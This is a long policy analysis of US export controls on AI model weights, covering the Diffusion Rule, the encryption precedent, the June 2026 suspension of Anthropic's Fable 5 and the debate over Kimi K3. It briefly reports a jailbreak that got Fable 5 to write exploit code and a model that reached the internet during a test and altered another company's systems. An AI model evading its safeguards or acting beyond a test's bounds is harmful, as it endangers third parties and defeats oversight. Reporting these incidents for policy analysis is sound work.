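A note to the entry excluded any model whose weights were already "published". The guidelines for data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, added that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". As a result, a developer could have posted a frontier model's weights online for everyone, including people in China, without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same weights to a single customer in Poland, and BIS would probably have refused it.

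The drafters gave several reasons for excluding published models. They knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had more compute and kept their better training methods secret. They also thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Their examples of who benefits were small groups that study safety or defend against cyberattacks, small companies that build translation apps, and governments that want to examine a model for themselves.

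Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a different explanation for the exclusion, that nobody can practically contain weights once they are public. That is true, and it explains why BIS didn't try to control weights that were already out, but not why it let developers publish new ones. In January 2025, the rule's drafters defended that choice by weighing its benefits against its risks, and said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

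The balance has since shifted. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which undermines the premise that open models are too weak to worry about. An official who applied the drafters' test today could reasonably decide either way. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, argues that the exclusion was wrong from the start because it left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

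### A threshold that rose with open models

A second note exempted closed models from control as open ones caught up. It covered any model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this limit as floating upwards. Developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to classify them.

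Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3×10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2×10²⁶, twice the original threshold, would then need no licence. The allowance for retraining an open model would also rise, to 7.5×10²⁵ operations. A company could keep a retrained version private and still export it freely if the extra training took no more than 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

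The drafters reasoned, much as Commey does about substitutes, that nobody would bother to divert a closed model weaker than one they could download. Under the note, open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, would also have determined how long each American model stayed under control. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the licence requirement would have lapsed after roughly that long. This estimate is rough because AISI's range is for cyber capability, while the note relied on general benchmarks.

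Training compute was also a weak measure of a model's ability. BIS chose it because, for a given design, models trained with more compute tend to perform better, though the agency promised to consider better measures. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The rule set a floor of 10²⁶ operations and specified that this number should not fall as training methods improved. A developer with efficient methods could therefore have stayed below the threshold while training a more capable model than those BIS was worried about.

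### Published information and the encryption precedent

The word "published" comes from section 734.7 of the export regulations, which long predates the Diffusion Rule. Unclassified technology or software counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The regulations generally don't apply to published material, so a scientist can post a paper online without first asking the Commerce Department for permission.

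In the 1990s the government made an exception for encryption. The State Department treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them.

Publication weakened the encryption export rules from the start. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. Meanwhile, the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but not of a disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version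 and rebuilt the program from it.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. His order, which the Diffusion Rule cites among its legal authorities, called for controlling encryption software because of what it can do, regardless of any information it conveys. Posting the software online therefore did not exempt it from control.

The courts never settled whether the government could lawfully require a licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before speaking. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the Commerce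 Department began letting people post encryption source code online if they notified the department. That April, in another case, a second appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were valid. Trade had probably done as much as the lawsuits to change the government's policy. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

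Part of this history carries over to weights. Encryption software crossed borders as soon as someone published it, and anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it. The people who went without it were mostly those who used whatever came with their browser. According to Commey, the rules delayed ordinary users but hardly delayed sophisticated ones.

Making a substitute was much easier for encryption, however. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely on his own, and a competent programmer could rebuild an algorithm from a textbook. Producing a frontier model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so nobody can rebuild one just from a paper about it. If the few organisations able to train such models all kept their weights private, the weights would stay scarce, which was never possible for encryption. Strong encryption also mainly protects its users, and the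 government's chief worry was losing the ability to listen in. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a more direct danger to other people, which strengthens the case for control.

The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. Judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights for that purpose. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although they also class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Since a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, those protections have included quick decisions and prompt court review.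 A licensing office bound by them could probably delay a model's release for some weeks of testing, but it would struggle to delay it for years.

### Rescission and the powers that remain

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before the main compliance date. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. In mid-2026 Tech Policy Press still described 4E091 as "currently not enforced", which suggests that the entry remained in the regulations.

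The law behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is still in force. It allows BIS to issue controls without first asking for public comment, so a new entry for weights could come quickly. BIS could also narrow the exclusion for published material, since the exclusion is only a regulation. It did so in 2020 for files used to 3D-print guns, and those files now stay under export control even after someone posts them online. That change is a closer precedent for weights than anything in the Diffusion Rule, though a similar change for weights would certainly be challenged in court.

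Some members of Congress doubted that BIS had enough power over AI. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have let BIS require licences for exports of certain AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) states that its purpose was to stop transfers to China. The bill's sponsor, Michael McCaul, said BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. BIS claimed the authority anyway that month, and no court ruled on the claim before the rescission.

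In April 2026 the same committee approved a bill concerning foreign adversaries that extract the technical features of closed American models, according to the Congress Docket's entry *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would therefore not affect weights that a developer publishes on purpose.

In June 2026 the executive branch briefly applied its export powers to two closed models hosted by Anthropic, although an essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. Open weights remain outside these controls. They are also excluded from the unpublished framework under which the White House now reviews new models that developers voluntarily submit, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

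### Acting before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, identifies publication as the point at which developers lose control of the weights. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints".

The Diffusion Rule suggests what the earlier points might be. Before training, a government can restrict chip sales. During training, it can impose duties on companies that rent out chips. The rule warned American cloud providers to check whether an export was planned when the US subsidiary of a company from outside the listed countries hired them to train a model above the threshold. After training, the government can require a licence before the finished weights leave the country and set conditions for storing them abroad.

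For open models, the last of these points matters only if publishing also requires a licence, and the drafters decided that it should not. Even without that exemption, the US government would have had less power over foreign developers than over American ones. It could fine an American developer that published without permission. It might claim jurisdiction over a Chinese model trained on chips subject to US rules, as the Diffusion Rule did for closed weights, but it could not stop the upload and could only punish the company afterwards, for instance by cutting it off from American suppliers. Of the points on this list, only chips and rented compute would therefore allow the US government to hold back a foreign open model before its release.

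Opponents reply that such controls have gaps and reduce American influence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and do serious harm, and to focus on the firms that provide access to models. A Just Security essay argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, defeating the purpose of open access, and would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Another, from August 2026, warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

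The point about identity checks is right, since a model that only approved people may download is no longer open. The warning about influence is harder to assess. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models while American ones were free to publish theirs, so export controls on American open weights cannot have caused the loss of influence so far, though a ban would presumably make it worse. Both objections are weaker against chip controls, which leave developers free to publish any model they manage to train.

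### Who would have waited

Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091, so its effect has to be inferred from its terms. It would most clearly have delayed companies from unlisted countries that wanted their own copy of a closed American frontier model, and they would have waited until an open model of similar ability appeared. There can't have been many such companies, because, as the drafters noted, developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves. Customers of the hosted service would not have had to wait.

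Thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, but the rule's storage conditions might have slowed some of them. Operators holding weights abroad under the rule's exceptions had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a terabyte of weights, this covered connections faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. These conditions might have lengthened the time a sophisticated adversary needed to get a substitute by theft, the first of the quantities Commey says nobody has measured. Any such delay would have applied only to copies stored outside the United States.

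The rule would not have delayed the release of any open-weight model, and in 2025 it might not have done so even without the exclusion. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule took effect. The company reported that R1's base model used 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3×10²⁴ operations by the drafters' formula, a thirtieth of the threshold.

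## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on two closed Anthropic models, and customers everywhere lost access the same night. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. In both cases the government could reach the developer and the developer still controlled the weights, so a delay was about as easy to impose as it will ever be.

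### From the order to the return of access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

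Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign person access, in any country. Bloomberg reporters saw the letter, and their story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), mentions a threat of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restriction was necessary. The legal basis was new, since the department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

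Most of what is known about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

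Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The first organisations to regain access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then OpenAI was facing a milder form of government intervention. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a release. On 26 June around 20 companies got access, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI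 releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | The public | 3 |
| 12 June–1 July | Fable 5 | No customers | 19 |
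| 12–26 June | Mythos 5 | No customers | 14 |
| 26 June–1 July | Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations | 5 |
| 26 June–9 July | GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies at first | 13 |

The government probably delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 by less than the 13 days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch and had expected that it might have to stagger the release. OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. The request may therefore have changed who used the model during those two weeks more than it changed the date of the full launch.

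### What the waiting achieved

Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company also made the government promises that may outlast the order: earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the government's research.

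It is doubtful that the order delayed anyone dangerous. When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could download. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the results favor its position. But if they are right, attackers could have used another model from the first day to do what the jailbreak allowed. The government may have worried that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and a short halt to check for this is easy to reverse when the model is hosted.

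Although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5, the order also covered Mythos 5, the version available only to vetted defenders. They lost access to it for at least two weeks, whereas a defender-first window would have given them access before others.

The GPT-5.6 preview looked more like a real staged release, though it lasted only 13 days. With Commey's baseline deployment speed and an adversary who needs six months on average to find a substitute, a window that short succeeds about 8% of the time. OpenAI presented the preview mainly as a test of its safeguards and of whether legitimate users could still work with them in place. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

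If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before Lutnick wrote his letter, and neither the letter nor the new classifier would have affected those copies.

### GLM-5.2 and the reaction abroad

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The company advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three as responses to the order and rules out coincidence.

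The order can't have caused Z.ai to make GLM-5.2, because a model of that size can't be trained overnight. It probably didn't determine the licence either, since Z.ai had already used the MIT licence for GLM-4.5 in July 2025. The company could have brought the release forward by a few days. 13 June was a Saturday, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. The order's influence is easiest to see in the marketing. Sakana's slogan makes little sense without the order, while Rio's model must have been nearly finished before Lutnick sent his letter.

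GLM-5.2 also did not replace what customers had lost. AISI found that it was about as good at hacking as closed models from February, and Anthropic was still selling Opus 4.8, which is newer than those. A foreign company that switched to GLM-5.2 that weekend was protecting itself against another sudden cut-off. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to consider open-weight models for that reason.

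Graylin and Rosenwasser's usage figures don't show how many customers took the advice. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July, so at most 19 days of that rise came after the order. Daily figures would help, but the launch of GLM-5.2 would distort them, because people try new models whatever the news is. Figures for older open models such as Kimi K2.7, which had no launch that weekend, would be more informative. A jump in their use from 13 June, especially outside the United States, would be decent evidence that the order drove customers away, as would foreign customers failing to return to Fable 5 in July.

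The loss of trust may still be real. A foreign bank that saw a model withdrawn on a Friday evening may trust its supplier less, even if it takes a year to act on that. So far, the evidence supports only an effect on marketing and perhaps on one release date.

### How the US review works

The order to Anthropic came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary review. Under his executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose trusted partners to receive the model early.

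In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. The text sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than a month. GPT-5.6 went through roughly a month of government previews and then 13 days with selected companies, about six weeks in all, though OpenAI was presumably still working on it for part of that time.

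A White House official said the review was voluntary after reporters wrote that GPT-5.6 had been given a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), citing the executive order as a bar on mandatory licensing. But the relevant clause provides only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. It leaves other laws untouched, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that stays out risks export controls. OpenAI accepted its staged release two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best model, so it is hard to treat its consent as free.

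White House officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Attendees told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and that the framework did not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged developers to submit versions close to the final one. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably have to submit models, and that some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without review.

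Smaller companies have had to guess at the threshold and at who the trusted partners are, Fortune (2026) found. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none "to hide how the program works". That seems right, because publishing the test would help developers prepare for it, whereas publishing a timetable would reveal nothing sensitive. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

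The June executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials excluded open models in the August framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them after release. At the same meeting, Mitchell reports, officials told companies that they might include open models later. Nine days afterwards, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), drawing on WIRED, described a plan to include them once they reached frontier capability. The administration also had a reason to be lenient with American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, wants them adopted around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

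### Whether open weights belong in the review

MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a testing contractor's mistake let it reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the August terms, that decision alone would exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the review, although a model that reaches the internet during a test can do the same damage whether or not its weights are public.

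One reply is that a voluntary American review would mostly burden the wrong developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers have little reason to seek Washington's favour, so American open models would wait while stronger Chinese ones came out on schedule. This is a good argument against a long review while Chinese models are ahead. It doesn't apply when an American developer is about to publish something that nobody else has published, which is when testing matters most.

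A more basic objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, so criminals will not be running the version that passed the review. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer.

MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave them out. The comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June. Distillation also produces a different and usually weaker model.

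A better answer to the objection is that testers can examine more than safeguards. The executive order's test concerns what a model is able to do, and testers can measure that after removing the safeguards themselves, with the same methods an attacker would use. If the stripped model can't do much harm, it doesn't matter that the safeguards can be removed, and if it can, officials and the developer learn this while the weights are still private. On this view, the objection shows that testers should examine an open model without its safeguards, and should do so before release, because release can't be undone.

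But if a model fails testing, the present framework gives officials no power to stop its publication, though they could warn defenders or pressure the developer, as they did with OpenAI. MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He expects the ban to be enforced through companies that store weights, such as Hugging Face, and cloud providers that rent out the chips to run the models. This would probably hinder opportunistic attackers, who depend on easy downloads and rented machines. It would do much less to stop groups with servers abroad, and MacCarthy himself concludes that dealing with them requires cooperation with China.

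### Lambert's forecast so far

On 12 July Lambert predicted that once the government had a right to review models, the process would "likely progress far slower for open models" than for closed ones. He argued that closed models are easier to secure and that their makers have far more effective lobbyists.

The opposite happened first, when the officials' framework left out open models altogether twenty-three days later. Open models faced no review, while closed ones faced a review of up to 30 days and then a partner stage. The lobbying premise also failed. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models.

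Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December shows how differently open and closed models had come to be treated. On Raschka's index, a closed model first reached Ergo's score on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. An American company had now published the weights of a model with about the same general ability as the one Commerce pulled from the market that summer, though the two may differ in hacking ability, which was the government's concern. Lambert predicted a ban or an indefinite delay within six months, a period that ends on 12 January 2027, but the Ergo release makes either look unlikely for American models.

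He could still be right about security if officials extend the review to open models. They could let Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July knowing that they could take it down again within hours by sending another letter. They could not withdraw published weights, so a careful reviewer would want longer than 30 days to decide on their release.

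## Kimi K3 and the American debate over a ban

The US government could halt Fable 5 because Anthropic was an American company and still held the weights. It could not halt Kimi K3 in the same way, because Moonshot AI was a Chinese company and published the model's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. In those eleven days American officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions, and American technology companies campaigned against restrictions on open models.

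### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them on each token, according to the model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Most of the weights belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others. A copy of Moonshot AI's release on Hugging Face stores the weights in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or 1.6 terabytes in total. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

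Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips, which suits a company with many customers, but a single user could probably manage with far fewer. Dell lists K3 as compatible with its XE9780 server, which holds eight Nvidia B300 chips with more than two terabytes of memory in total. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, but cloud companies rent similar ones by the hour.

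K3 came close to the best closed models in general ability. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that it ranked third on one independent index, second on another and first in a contest for building web pages. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on a test of command-line work (88.3 to 88.0) and much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (43.5 to 53.3). Some of its wins are doubtful. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Fable 5's safeguards had diverted 35% of those tasks to a fallback model.

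K3 was much weaker at hacking than the strongest models it was compared with. The British and American testing institutes examined it before its weights were released, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on software flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* still ranks it first among open-weight models on this test.

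In July, K3 was a greater threat to American AI companies' sales than to computer security. The hacking ability came with its successor, K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

### The measures officials considered

Some officials had already tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and separately drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to secure supply chains. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning.

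Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave the other side a reason to try again. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other ideas that officials floated after the announcement: a national emergency declaration, a ban on government use, disclosure requirements, and summonses to hostile congressional committees.

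The government published no text for most of these ideas, so the table gives their likely reach.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Copies already downloaded | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Anyone supplying the developer with goods, software or technology under US export rules | No effect | No effect, unless they supply the developer |
| Sanctions or emergency powers | Americans who deal with the developer | Unclear, since the licence to use them comes from the developer | Mainly those who rely on American banks or hosts |
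| Hosting liability | American companies that host the model | Hosted copies, but probably not private ones | Customers of American hosts |
| Supply-chain rule | American sellers and hosts, possibly users | Depends on the wording | Customers of American hosts |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Only copies in government systems or suppliers' products | No effect |
| Disclosure or origin label | Companies selling products built on the model | No effect | No effect |
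| Official warning | Nobody | No effect | No effect |

The Entity List requires licences from those who supply a listed company, as Truth on the Market explains, although people often describe it as a ban on the company's products. A person who downloads K3 supplies Moonshot with nothing. Just Security calls the idea of applying export controls to imports "puzzling". A designation could still deter American hosts, because a cloud company that needed to exchange technical information with Moonshot might prefer to drop the model rather than seek legal advice on every exchange.

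*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that sanctions would go further because K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Full financial sanctions would bar Americans from making or paying for such an agreement. The largest hosts would have to stop offering K3 or break its licence, while the position of smaller companies that had taken the weights for free would be less certain.

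In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, but it did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had to switch anyway. A downloaded model, however, keeps working just as well without updates, although better models will overtake it.

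A disclosure rule would be the mildest of the binding measures, but it might still affect some companies. PBS reported that the American maker of the popular coding tool Cursor acknowledged in 2026 that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model. A label disclosing this would let customers decide whether they mind.

### The arguments over a ban

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which the company denies. Neither official called for an end to open weights. Kratsios praised open development and ordinary distillation, and Bessent threatened "sanctions and Entity List designations" only for theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

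Others worried about security and dependence. Some raised the possibility of backdoors in Chinese models. Seven senators compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American telecom companies are still removing after six years. According to Sharma, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for that work, and the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. The senators' fear of acting too late is understandable, but a company can replace a model much more cheaply than a network of radio masts. Sharma estimates that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and thinks a government able to retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet dependent.

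It is also difficult to oppose Chinese models while supporting open ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same. In August, an American company looking for the strongest model it could run on its own machines would probably have chosen a Chinese one.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, the letter of 24 July. ComplexDiscovery reports that the number of signatories roughly doubled within a day and had reached 77 by the following Tuesday. By early September it had passed 230, according to Sharma. Signatories of Microsoft's version accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as strong as those of attackers, who will have advanced AI in any case. They also argue that dependence on a few closed models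 creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more compute.

The letter does not mention China. This made it easier to sign, but it leaves unclear how many of the companies would object to a measure against Moonshot alone. Just Security quotes a more direct industry appeal for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide".

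Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on 27 July after critics accused the company of wanting a ban. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and that a ban would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

Amodei thinks the greater danger is that an authoritarian government builds the world's most powerful models and uses them for conquest or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, let alone whether American businesses use them. The worst case might be a model trained in secret for an army. The lesser danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei agrees that open weights may raise this risk, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but he says "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban on use by those businesses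 would therefore not affect the attackers.

He proposed three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests, which he thinks would have to be global, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim about defenders. He argued that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Neither side offered measurements to support its view of whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, and the answer may well differ between software and biology.

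Amodei's argument is sound against a ban on business use. It is weaker against a ban on distribution like the one MacCarthy proposes in Tech Policy Press, because that would also make the models somewhat harder for some criminals to obtain.

Each camp suspected the other of defending its profits. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's sources said that those developers or their allies approached the administration with an idea for a ban every three to five months. Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* notes that Amodei admitted a ban would protect his company. Just Security is also suspicious of his alternatives to a ban, and regards action against distillation as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors.

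The signatories had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on, and many of the smaller companies build products on models they get for free. AFP reported in *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) that many businesses preferred Chinese models because they cost less, even where the American ones were more powerful. Brookings warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and points to the higher car prices that followed American tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles.

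OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way. Both sell closed models, yet they signed the letter after initially staying off it. They may have agreed with it, or seen that not signing was hurting Anthropic's reputation.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, published in the online journal Lawfare on 4 November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examined what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on).

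To write a ban, lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council raises the cases of an American company running one on its own servers, an American startup improving one, and an improved version hosted in Europe. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 contains one attempt at a definition, which covers "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a listed company's system, whether through further training, distillation, compression or merging with another model.

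Such a definition can be hard to apply. If a startup has retrained K3, an investigator who obtains the startup's weights can compare them with Moonshot's and will usually find that most have barely changed. Distillation leaves no such trace, because the new model learns from K3's answers and can have an entirely different structure, so the investigator would need the startup's training records. If the startup offers only a hosted product, even comparing the weights requires its cooperation or a court order.

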